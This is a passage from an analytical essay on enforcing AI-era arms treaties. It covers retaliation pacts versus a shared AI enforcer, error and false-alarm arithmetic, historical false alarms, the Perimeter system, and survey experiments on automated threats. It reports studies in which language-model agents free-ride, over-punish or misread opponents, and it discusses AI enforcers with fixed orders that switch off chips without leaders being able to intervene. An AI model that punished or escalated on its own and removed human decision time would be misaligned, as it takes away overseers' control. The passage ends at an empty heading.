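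In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto asks why someone who has been cheated should go to the trouble of taking revenge or warning others when they could simply cut ties. If states A and B have an arms treaty, A can't escape the harm from B's cheating by cutting ties, because B's extra weapons threaten A whether or not the two deal with each other. A also has nobody else to leave the punishment to, so free-riding is a much smaller problem for a pact between the US and China than for one among dozens of countries.

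If one country leaves an agreement to cut pollution, the rest can punish it by polluting more, but this hurts them too, and the threat becomes less believable as the number of members grows. In a model the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994, a self-enforcing environmental treaty can have many members only when full cooperation would gain them little. Arms treaties are somewhat easier to enforce this way, because a state that rearms in response to a violation gains some protection from the weapons.

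Under automated retaliation, once the states have published their rules, no state can quietly decline to punish a member that cheats. But when writing its rule, each state can commit itself to mild retaliation and hope that the others commit to harsh retaliation. To prevent this, the members would have to negotiate each state's share of the punishment before the pact began.

States can also free-ride on a shared enforcer by leaving others to fund it. In an experiment published in 2012, Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let people either fine free-riders themselves or pay in advance into a common fund for punishing them. The fund prevailed over individual fines when it also punished players who hadn't paid into it. A treaty could copy this by counting unpaid dues as a violation, or by collecting the deposits before any state receives the benefits of membership.

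### When one violation wins for good

Suppose that cheating alone yields 50 in the first year instead of 5, because it brings a large military or economic gain. With everything else unchanged, grim trigger then requires δ ≥ (50 − 3)/(50 − 1), or about 0.96 instead of 0.5. An uncertain gain raises the threshold less. If cheating alone has a 10% chance of yielding 50 and otherwise yields 5, the average is 9.5 and the threshold is about 0.76.

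These figures still assume that the others can punish the winner afterwards. If the winner could collect 5 a year forever, no discount factor would be high enough to make compliance worthwhile, since complying brings only 3. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that states hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which requires later chances to impose a penalty. A state with overwhelming AI might no longer face any such penalty.

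An ordinary enforcer has the same problem. If it relies on fines, qF must exceed 47, so an enforcer that catches half of all violations needs a fine worth more than 94. At δ = 0.9, a state values endless mutual compliance at only 30. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers escrow, in which a state would hand over assets and lose them if it abused its position. Escrow doesn't depend on the other states keeping any leverage, but a sum that looks huge today might look trivial to a state whose AI had transformed its economy. The enforcer in the Acemoglu and Wolitzky model also has no reason to punish anyone if the treaty is about to become worthless, because it has no future contributions to protect. An AI with fixed orders would still punish violations, which is probably the best argument for building one that way.

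The enforcer would have to stop the violation before it succeeded, for example by switching off the chips. Suppose it stops a share s of attempts. A state that it stops gets 1 that year and every year after, because the treaty collapses. A state that succeeds gets 50 and then 1 a year. With δ at 0.9, cheating is worth 59 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, and complying is worth 30. The state complies if s is at least 0.59. If the state cares nothing about later years, s must be at least 0.96.

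The same arithmetic applies to rivals who try to sabotage the project from outside. An enforcer with monitors and off-switches in every data centre should stop more attempts than those rivals can, but only in the data centres it knows about. Alternatively, each state could show that its AI lacks the dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such measures foreclosure guarantees and lists reasons to doubt them. Unreliable refusals and hidden models are as much a problem here as they are for treaty-following agents. A research system that looks harmless might also invent the weapon or help build a successor without the safeguards.

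It is far from certain that AI can give anyone an advantage this large. A government that doubts this is possible has less reason to gamble on it, and if the advantage would be temporary, the others might still be able to punish that government later.

### What people do when they can punish each other

For decades, economists have studied punishment with public goods games, in which each player receives money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everybody gives everything, but each player earns more by giving nothing.

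Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, with 7,100 people and 360 versions of the game. They varied 14 features, including group size (2 to 20 players) and the number of rounds (1 to 30). They ran each game with and without an option for players to pay to reduce each other's earnings.

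Punishment raised the average contribution from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it also destroyed money, on average more than it created. On a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes fully, group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of tests they fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect varied widely between groups of games. In the worst group, punishment cut earnings from 0.78 to 0.44, and in the best it raised them from 0.56 to 0.80. Whether players could talk to each other predicted the effect better than any other feature.

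This result suggests that retaliation pacts could increase compliance without improving the overall outcome. In the theory, the threat of punishment is enough to make everyone comply, so nobody has to carry it out, but the players in the experiment punished each other often enough to wipe out the gains. However, they were strangers with no pre-announced rules. Alsobay and colleagues also did not test a common enforcer, so the experiment can't show that one would have wasted less.

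People seem to want a means of punishment once they have seen it work. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, players chose in each round between a group that allowed members to punish and reward each other and one that did not. Most initially avoided the group with punishment, but by the final rounds 93% had joined it.

### What language models do

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated this design with language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy had 20 tokens it could contribute to the common pot. Those who joined the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens. They could spend a token either to take three from another member or to give another member one. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully, and 40 if everyone free-rode.

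Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for the human players, and nearly always chose the sanctioning group. The reasoning models did much worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and chose the sanctioning group only 28% of the time. On its medium setting, o3-mini chose that group every time but contributed only 11 tokens. On its high setting, it used punishment more than any other model and earned 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed. The researchers could afford only one run at that setting. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike the human players. The successful models may therefore have cooperated because they were inclined to, with little help from deterrence.

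*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that punishment lowered contributions among AI agents. Groups of four agents, all versions of the Qwen 2.5 model, played ten rounds with 20 tokens each. Adding punishment to this game raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the agents' contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the sizes tended to punish the most generous players. The largest model targeted low contributors, as people usually do, yet its contributions still fell slightly. Being punished in one round had almost no effect on whether an agent punished others in the next. The software recorded some unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the agents probably punished more than the data show.

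These two experiments are weak evidence of how a treaty AI would behave. All the models tested are now much less capable than the best models, and none had been trained to enforce anything. A state would also give its retaliation AI explicit rules rather than ask it to improvise. But the results count against assuming that a group of AI agents with the power to punish will develop stable deterrence on their own.

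Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested newer models, including versions of Google's Gemini 3, and compared several ways of making cooperation pay. They used six models and four games, among them the prisoner's dilemma. When a game was played only once with no further help, all the models cheated throughout. The researchers then tried four changes:

- The same players met repeatedly.
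- Players met new partners but could see their records.
- Players could hand their decision to a mediator, which followed a published plan and chose moves depending on who else had handed over theirs.
- Players could sign contracts that required payments for particular moves.

In theory, all four mechanisms can support the same cooperative outcomes among rational players. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners varied. The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly self-interested. Cooperation grew when the researchers let the more successful models become more common.

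The mediator and the contracts resemble a shared enforcer, and repeated play resembles a retaliation pact, so these results are the most direct experimental support for the enforcer. But the comparison somewhat favors the enforcer, because Tewolde and colleagues gave the players a trustworthy mediator and binding contracts, which states don't have. The collapse with changing partners also matters less for two rivals who will face each other for decades.

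### Peers and institutions in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of punishment in a setting closer to AI treaties. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Those who skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster in which they lose everything. If they move 1.5 times as fast, skipping safety work is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below about 33%, and developers do the work on their own when the risk is above 78%. Between those figures, all developers would be better off if everyone did the work, but each is tempted to skip it.

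Two developers can promise each other to be safe before they race. If one breaks the promise, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Developers who make no promise face no punishment. Over time, developers copy strategies that do well, including keeping the promise but leaving punishment to others.

Promises backed by punishment reduced unsafe behaviour when the danger was in the middle range, and left developers free to take risks when it was low. Results were similar whether the other developer or the institution did the punishing. This is a little surprising, because the institution has advantages in the model. A developer that punishes its rival also slows itself down, whereas the institution loses nothing by punishing, needs no incentive and never fails to do it. When developers punished each other and this slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some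 made the promise and broke it. Safety improved when the punisher was slowed less than a third as much as the offender.

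## How mistakes start and spread

Most of the calculations so far assume that states break the treaty only on purpose and that their rivals always notice. But a state could exceed the weapons cap by accident, for example if a contractor delivered 50 drones with the wrong software. Its rival's AI could also report a violation that did not happen (a false alarm) or miss a real one. The damage depends on who acts on the error and how the other states respond.

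### The echo between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and B accidentally exceeds the cap in year two. In year three, A copies the violation while B copies A's compliance. In year four, B exceeds the cap and A complies, and they continue to alternate in this way.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | complies | complies | cheats | complies | cheats |
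| **B** | complies | cheats by accident | complies | cheats | complies |

Each state now gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, and only another accident can change the pattern. If the state whose turn it is to cheat complies by accident, both go back to complying. If the other state cheats by accident, both cheat every year until a further accident restarts the alternation. When accidental compliance is as likely as accidental cheating, and both are rare, the states spend a quarter of their time complying, half of it alternating and a quarter in an arms race. Their long-run average is

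¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the general result, which is the average of the four payoffs in the table, the same as two governments would get by tossing a coin every year.

The accident rate doesn't appear in this sum. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that even arbitrarily rare errors drastically worsen the results of tit-for-tat. The rate only determines how long the decline takes. If each state has a 1% chance of an accident every year, the first one comes after about 50 years on average, and the treaty may be obsolete by then. If each state's AI instead decides daily, with a 1% chance of error each time, the first accident comes after about 50 days on average. Responding faster makes cheating less attractive, but it can also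 mean more decisions and therefore more chances for error.

Even 2.25 may be too high, because it assumes that states comply by accident as often as they cheat by accident. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2024) cites earlier work arguing that accidental cheating is the more common error between states. If accidental cheating is the only error, the alternation eventually turns into a permanent arms race, and the long-run average falls to 1. Under grim trigger, a single accidental violation ends the treaty.

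### Generosity and contrition

A can stop the echo by letting some violations pass. Suppose A forgives each violation with probability g, and B considers cheating once and then complying. B gains 2 this year and, if A retaliates, loses 3 next year. If B values both years equally, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3(1 − g) ≥ 2,

so A can forgive up to one violation in three. Game theorists call this strategy generous tit-for-tat. A less patient B leaves less room for mercy. With δ at 0.9, A can forgive only 26% of violations, and with δ at 0.67 it can't forgive any.

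If both states forgive a third of violations, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. Molander found that a player can be somewhat generous without inviting exploitation, and that holds here because a state still gains nothing by cheating. Forgiveness does reduce the penalty for cheating, though. A state that always cheated would average 2.33 a year against a generous rival, instead of 1 against a rival that never forgave, and the generous rival would average 0.67 instead of 1.

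A government might struggle to defend pardoning one violation in three at random, and its rival couldn't easily check that the choice was random. The government could get a similar effect by making every punishment a third smaller than the offence. If B built 50 drones too many, A would respond with 33 extra, B with 22 and A with 15, and the exchange would fade out. Herrera and Kydd report that in earlier studies where players could cooperate by degrees, those who gave somewhat more than they received did well.

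In contrite tit-for-tat, a state accepts punishment that it has earned. Both states start in good standing, and a state loses its standing if it cheats without provocation. Each state complies unless it is in good standing and its rival is not. If B cheats by accident, B gets 5 that year and A gets 0. The next year, A punishes B while B complies, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. This restores B's standing, and both states return to 3. A state that deliberately cheats every year gains nothing from this rule, because it is always in bad standing and averages 1.

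When accidents are the only kind of error, contrition does very well. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that each began with a population of constant cheaters. Successful strategies spread, and new ones appeared at random. When the payoff for cheating a cooperating partner was 5.5, 79 of the runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. According to Herrera and Kydd, *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that contrition did better than generosity once more than 1% of moves went wrong.

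### When the two sides disagree about what happened

Contrition works only if both states agree on who cheated first. Suppose A's satellites mistake 50 of B's farming drones for weapons. A believes B has lost its good standing and punishes it. B knows it complied, so it sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack and punishes A the next year. A thinks its own punishment was just and counts B's as a second violation. Both consider themselves innocent, and their average payoff falls to 2.5, as it does under ordinary tit-for-tat.

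More accurate sensors would prevent some of these quarrels, but states that agree on the facts can still disagree about which act was a violation. Herrera and Kydd use the outbreak of the First World War as an example. The Allies thought Germany had started it by invading Belgium, while the Germans blamed Russia for mobilising first. The two sides of the invented treaty could have the same sort of argument about B's 400 human-supervised drones.

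To recover from such disagreements, at least one side must go back to complying without an apology. Under a strategy called Pavlov, a state complies if both sides made the same move in the previous round and cheats if they didn't. After an accident or a misreading, both states cheat once and then comply. Herrera and Kydd propose a more elaborate strategy, called Don't Look Back in Anger, in which a state retaliates when its rival exploits it, unless that loss came straight after a gain, and complies again after two rounds of mutual cheating.

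The table compares five strategies using the invented payoffs. The middle columns show each state's average payoff after a single error, once the immediate effects have passed. The last column shows the average payoff that each strategy gives an opponent that always cheats.

| Strategy of both states | After an accident | After a misreading | Constant cheater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
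| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |

All the strategies that recover from a misreading also let a cheater keep more of its gains, and Pavlov lets it keep the most. Against Pavlov, a constant cheater gets 5 one year and 1 the next, which is worth more than 3 every year to any government that prefers an earlier payoff to a later one. Pavlov therefore can't protect this treaty, though it could if a lone cheater got 4 instead of 5. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant, Prudent Pavlov, that is stable and corrects both kinds of error.

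Herrera and Kydd tested nine strategies in a tournament where players had a 10% chance of cheating by accident and a 10% chance of mistaking compliance for cheating. Each player earned 5 when both complied and 2 when both cheated. Two players using contrite tit-for-tat averaged 2.17, while two using Don't Look Back in Anger averaged 3.89. A constant cheater earned 3.18 against Don't Look Back in Anger and 2.03 against contrite tit-for-tat. Over 1,000 generations, Don't Look Back in Anger became the most common strategy.

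Cheating was less tempting in that tournament than in the invented treaty, because cheating while the other side complied earned 6, only one point more than mutual compliance. Under the invented payoffs, a state that cheated every second year would average 3.25 against Don't Look Back in Anger, more than it would get by complying. A strategy that restores peace between two basically honest rivals may therefore fail to deter a calculating one. But states do sometimes resume cooperation without agreeing about who was in the wrong. The US and China never agreed about that after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, yet they punished each other for a while and then started cooperating again.

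### Punishing without deciding who is guilty

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members can't observe each other's output. They see only the market price, which may fall because a member has secretly overproduced or because customers are buying less. The members agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

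In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so the firms know that a low price reflects weak demand. They must start a price war anyway, because if they ignored the low price, each would have a reason to overproduce from then on. Green and Porter give an example with numbers close to estimates for American railway freight in the 1880s. Price wars break out about once a year and last ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none has cheated.

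A treaty could work the same way. Suppose A and B agree on one measure of compliance, and suspend the cap for two years whenever that measure sounds an alarm. The alarm sounds in 90% of years in which one of them cheats, but also in 5% of years in which both comply. With δ at 0.9, two years is just long enough to deter cheating, but one year is too short. The states comply for about 20 years at a time and then have an arms race for two, so they average 2.82 a year, much better than the 2.25 they would get from tit-for-tat with rare errors.

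But every member has to observe the same signal, or they won't know whether the agreement is in force. If A's satellites reported a violation and B's didn't, A would start building weapons while B still expected it to comply. A retaliation pact in which each state relies on its own sensors can't meet this condition, but a split arrangement with shared detection could. The politics would still be difficult, since both governments would have to rearm for two years while believing neither had done anything wrong.

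### What happens to strategies written by AI

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) had language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the invented treaty. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. Twelve simulated agents, four of each type, then played against each other. Successful agents gradually replaced the others until only one type was left. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping between cooperation and cheating.

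The table shows how many of 500 runs ended with only aggressive agents when the model received the study's default prompt.

| Model | No errors | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% |

Errors helped the aggressive agents with all four models and all three styles of prompt. Without errors, aggressive agents mostly end up in mutual cheating, while cooperative agents do well with each other. Errors interrupt that cooperation and remove much of its advantage. Even with errors, the aggressive agents in this table won less than a third of the runs, the share they would win if all the types were equally good. In another test, eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start, so aggressive agents would win 67% of the runs by chance. Claude's won 12% without errors and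 60% with them.

These simulations are only a rough guide to treaties. An error rate of one move in ten is high, and both players can see when a move has been flipped, so the study doesn't test disagreements about what happened. The models wrote aggressive strategies because they were prompted to. Each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies, and Zúñiga Bolívar warns that the findings apply only to those sets, not to everything the models might write. Cooperation seemed to survive errors better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference could be due to chance.

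A small change in how an agent is described can greatly change how often it cooperates. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of GPT-5.2 agents the same strategic personality in two different formats. The agents cooperated 98% of the time with one format and 23% with the other. The same change had a much smaller effect, about 27 percentage points on average, when GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies. Two of the other three models also reacted more strongly when they played against copies of themselves. If this carries over to treaties, testing each state's AI separately would underestimate how much a small difference could affect their behavior once they dealt with each other.

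An AI can also misread its rival when its sensors work correctly. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed the reasoning of a small open model in 30-round games. When the model played against tit-for-tat, it misidentified its opponent's strategy at the end of nearly half the rounds. As rounds of mutual cheating accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always cheats, and so kept cheating. In 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had considered the right one earlier and dropped it. Its confidence grew during the game whether it was right or wrong.

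Models also differ in how readily they forgive. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) found that, in tournaments with older models, Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after someone had cheated, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that cheated. Two states that let different companies' models decide when to forgive might therefore end up with very different policies without having chosen them. This is another reason to write the rules for punishment as short, ordinary programs.

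### Breakdown with and without an enforcer

In the model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, a group without an enforcer relies on grim trigger, so one accidental failure to contribute can end cooperation across the whole group. They cite accounts of societies with weak or absent states, such as a study of Somalia, in which small offences started major feuds. In a group with an enforcer, general breakdown takes two errors, an accidental offence by a member and then the enforcer's failure to punish it.

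Suppose five states each have a 1% chance of an accidental violation every year. If any violation ends the treaty, it will last about 20 years on average. If the treaty ends only when the enforcer also fails to respond, and the enforcer fails 1% of the time, it will last about 2,000 years. The second figure assumes that violations and enforcer failures are independent. A cyberattack that made a factory exceed its quota and also blinded the enforcer's sensors would cause both at once.

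The argument also leaves out mistakes that the enforcer makes by itself. Suppose every AI, national or shared, has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes it punish all the states it watches. In a retaliation pact with five members, one of the five AIs would wrongly punish the other four states about once every 20 years. A shared enforcer would wrongly punish all five states about once a century. Counting each punished state separately, the pact averages one wrongful punishment every five years and the shared enforcer one every 20 years.

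The shared enforcer does less harm by that count, and the states it wrongs have no automatic retaliation that could start an echo. But the harm probably grows faster than the number of victims. If A's AI wrongly cuts off B's chips, the other members can lend B computing power and press A to back down. If a shared enforcer wrongly switches off the data centres of all five, no member is left to help, and the states may need those computers to find the fault.

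### Counting false alarms

Suppose a watcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of raising a false alarm about each state it watches. If five states in a pact each watch the other four, there are 20 chances of a false alarm every day, so one occurs about every 500 days. A single enforcer watching the same five states has five chances a day, so it raises a false alarm about every 2,000 days.

The gap widens as more states join. With ten members, the pact raises a false alarm about every 111 days and the enforcer about every 1,000 days. With only two members, the rates are equal, because two states watching each other have as many chances of error as one enforcer watching both. An equally accurate shared enforcer would therefore not reduce false alarms in a treaty between just the US and China.

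False alarms matter more when real violations are rare. Suppose one of the five states commits a real violation once every ten years and both arrangements catch it. In that time the pact also raises about seven false alarms, so about seven out of eight alarms are false. With the enforcer, about two out of three are false. Under either arrangement, a government should doubt any alarm it learns of, and if it had fixed orders to punish at once, most of the states punished would be innocent.

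Several watchers are less likely than one to miss a violation. If each of B's four rivals has an independent 50% chance of spotting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 94%, while a single enforcer with the same sensors catches only half. Designers can make the enforcer's alarm more sensitive, but this usually causes more false alarms too.

### Votes and shared faults

The states could instead have five AI judges assess the evidence about each state, and count something as a violation only if at least three agree. The judges could belong to a shared enforcer or to the states themselves. If each judge has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, three will hardly ever raise one about the same state at the same time.

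| Arrangement for five states | One false alarm about every |
|---|---|
| Each state watches the other four | 500 days |
| One enforcer watches all five | 2,000 days |
| Three of five independent judges must agree | 55 million years |
| The same vote, if a tenth of each judge's false alarms have a cause that affects all five judges | 20,000 days (55 years) |

The figure of 55 million years is not credible because it depends entirely on the judges having nothing in common. Real AI systems may share training data, chips, satellite images or an underlying model, so a single fault could make several judges err together. This is called a common-cause failure. If a tenth of the judges' false alarms arise this way, the vote does only ten times better than a single enforcer. Adding more judges would not help, because the shared fault would mislead them too.

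Voting can reduce or increase the number of missed violations. If each of five judges independently recognises 80% of violations, a majority will recognise 94%. But if each recognises only 40%, a majority will recognise 32%, which is worse than a single judge. Shared faults also limit the benefit of voting. If none of the judges can recognise a tenth of violations, they will catch at most 90% however they vote. A state that learned of this blind spot would exploit it, raising the share of missed violations well above a tenth.

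Under a retaliation pact, the states' AIs can make the same mistake even if each state owns its own system. If several governments bought their systems from the same company, one bad update could make them all retaliate on the same day. A third country could also trigger mistaken retaliation deliberately, for example by feeding false signals to satellites that both rivals use. States could reduce the danger by having some of the AI judges rely on different evidence, such as inspectors' visits or electricity records, instead of giving the same satellite images to five different models.

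### What stopped real false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system, which passed the same false picture to all of them. Missile crews went on alert, and fighter aircraft took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the radar stations and satellites, which had detected no launches. Several screens showing the same attack were no stronger evidence than one, because they all depended on the same data.

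In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar caused two more false alarms in the United States. It inserted 2s into messages that should have reported zero incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. This time officers became suspicious because the command centres' displays didn't match and the numbers kept changing. The radars and satellites again showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the US had launched one missile and then four more. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide what to report several minutes before ground radar could have detected real missiles. He wasn't certain the alarm was false, but he reported a malfunction because he didn't fully trust the new system and thought the US would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

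People stopped the American errors by checking a source that didn't share the fault, but the Soviet error was stopped by one man's judgement, which is a much weaker safeguard. None of the three errors led to a launch, and no other such error has so far, so we can't tell from them how often the safeguards would fail. But a program set to retaliate as soon as the warning system reported an attack would have retaliated in all three cases.

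Automated systems can also cause trouble without a false report, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. An American fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% from the day's opening level before recovering most of the loss.

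An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover when it resumed. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The pause required a common body with the power to halt everyone, because a single trader who stopped their own program would not have stopped the others.

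States in a retaliation pact could agree to a similar pause whenever penalties passed a certain level within a month. They could also check each alarm before acting on it. In the invented treaty, delaying punishment from 12 months to 13 would raise the lowest δ at which the treaty held only from 0.50 to 0.53. If the penalties are tariffs or deposits, a month of checking therefore weakens the treaty only slightly, and states can reverse these penalties if the alarm turns out to be false. But states might not have time to check if a month's secret advantage could win a war, and they could not undo a strike on a data centre.

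## Whether automatic punishment deters or escalates

Taking a month to check an alarm can stop a mistake from spreading, but it also gives a cheater time to bargain and hope for mercy. Supporters of automatic punishment want to remove that hope. They often use the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other can still swerve. A government makes the same kind of commitment when its AI will punish every violation, whatever its leaders later prefer.

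Critics point out that automatic punishment takes away a state's chance to hold back when it has misread another. Leaders use the hours or days after a provocation to check the facts, send private messages and look for a way to back down. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, warn that autonomous weapons can cut the time between spotting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, and that too much automation can undermine the diplomatic channels states use to calm a crisis.

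Both sides could be right, since the certainty of punishment can deter violations while a pause before punishing gives leaders time to stop an incident from escalating. Suppose that when humans decide on punishment, there is a 10% chance of a deliberate violation each year and a 5% chance of an accident or false alarm. If leaders defuse nine incidents in ten, the yearly risk of a serious crisis is 1.5%. Suppose automation cuts deliberate violations to 2% but leaves accidents and false alarms at 5%. If half of these incidents now escalate, the risk is 3.5%, more than twice as high. With these numbers, automation lowers the risk only if at least 79% of incidents don't escalate.

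### Perimeter and the doomsday machine

The strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic punishment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine was a computer linked to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device without further orders. Kahn thought the machine would frighten an enemy very effectively, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a failure would kill everyone.

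The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, dates the design to the 1970s and describes a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyists' wiki, the system shut down if the link still worked and no further sign of attack appeared for a set period, probably between 15 minutes and an hour.

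Accounts differ on how much the Soviet Perimeter system left to people. Blair wrote that it allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically once the top commanders were dead. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a human would still make the final decision. These accounts may describe different stages of the launch, because an officer would launch rockets that broadcast firing codes to the missile silos, and the missiles there could then launch without further orders.

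Much of the public evidence about Perimeter comes from a few former insiders, including Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet rocket forces. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed him, said in 2009 that the system was still in place but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. American and Russian officials were reluctant to discuss it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

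Perimeter therefore automated the handover of authority but, on most accounts, left the decision to punish with a person. It was also secret, so it could hardly deter an enemy who had never heard of it. Two of Thompson's sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said that it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if Moscow is destroyed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Certain punishment can thus give leaders time to deliberate, as well as take it away. An AI that punished treaty violations while its government was still able to object would be closer to Kahn's machine, because it would remove that time, though its penalty would be far smaller.

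### Whether automated threats are more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the steering-wheel argument with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

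The table gives the effect of the automated version compared with the version in which Putin decided.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to cross Putin's line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
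| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference, about 39% in both | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the published version of the study, suggests that they may have felt less sure how likely a strike was when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that a frightening new machine would help them explain to voters why they had backed down.

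An explicit threat made a difference even without automation. The first group also read a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. A treaty member might therefore get much of the benefit by publishing its penalties and letting its leaders decide whether to impose them.

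The experiments measured what people said about an imaginary crisis in which a nuclear threat supported an invasion. Tariffs in defence of a treaty might work differently. The respondents also knew that the automatic system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to prove it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that automation is hard to demonstrate because it resides in software. A state that automates its response but can't prove it loses the ability to back down, and its rival doesn't know.

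If automated threats work, aggressors can use them too. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the US needs its own dead hand to deter nuclear attack, but in the experiment, Russia used the same kind of machine to protect a conquest. States that develop reliable automatic punishment to enforce a treaty would also be developing a tool for blackmail.

### What AI models did in nuclear crises

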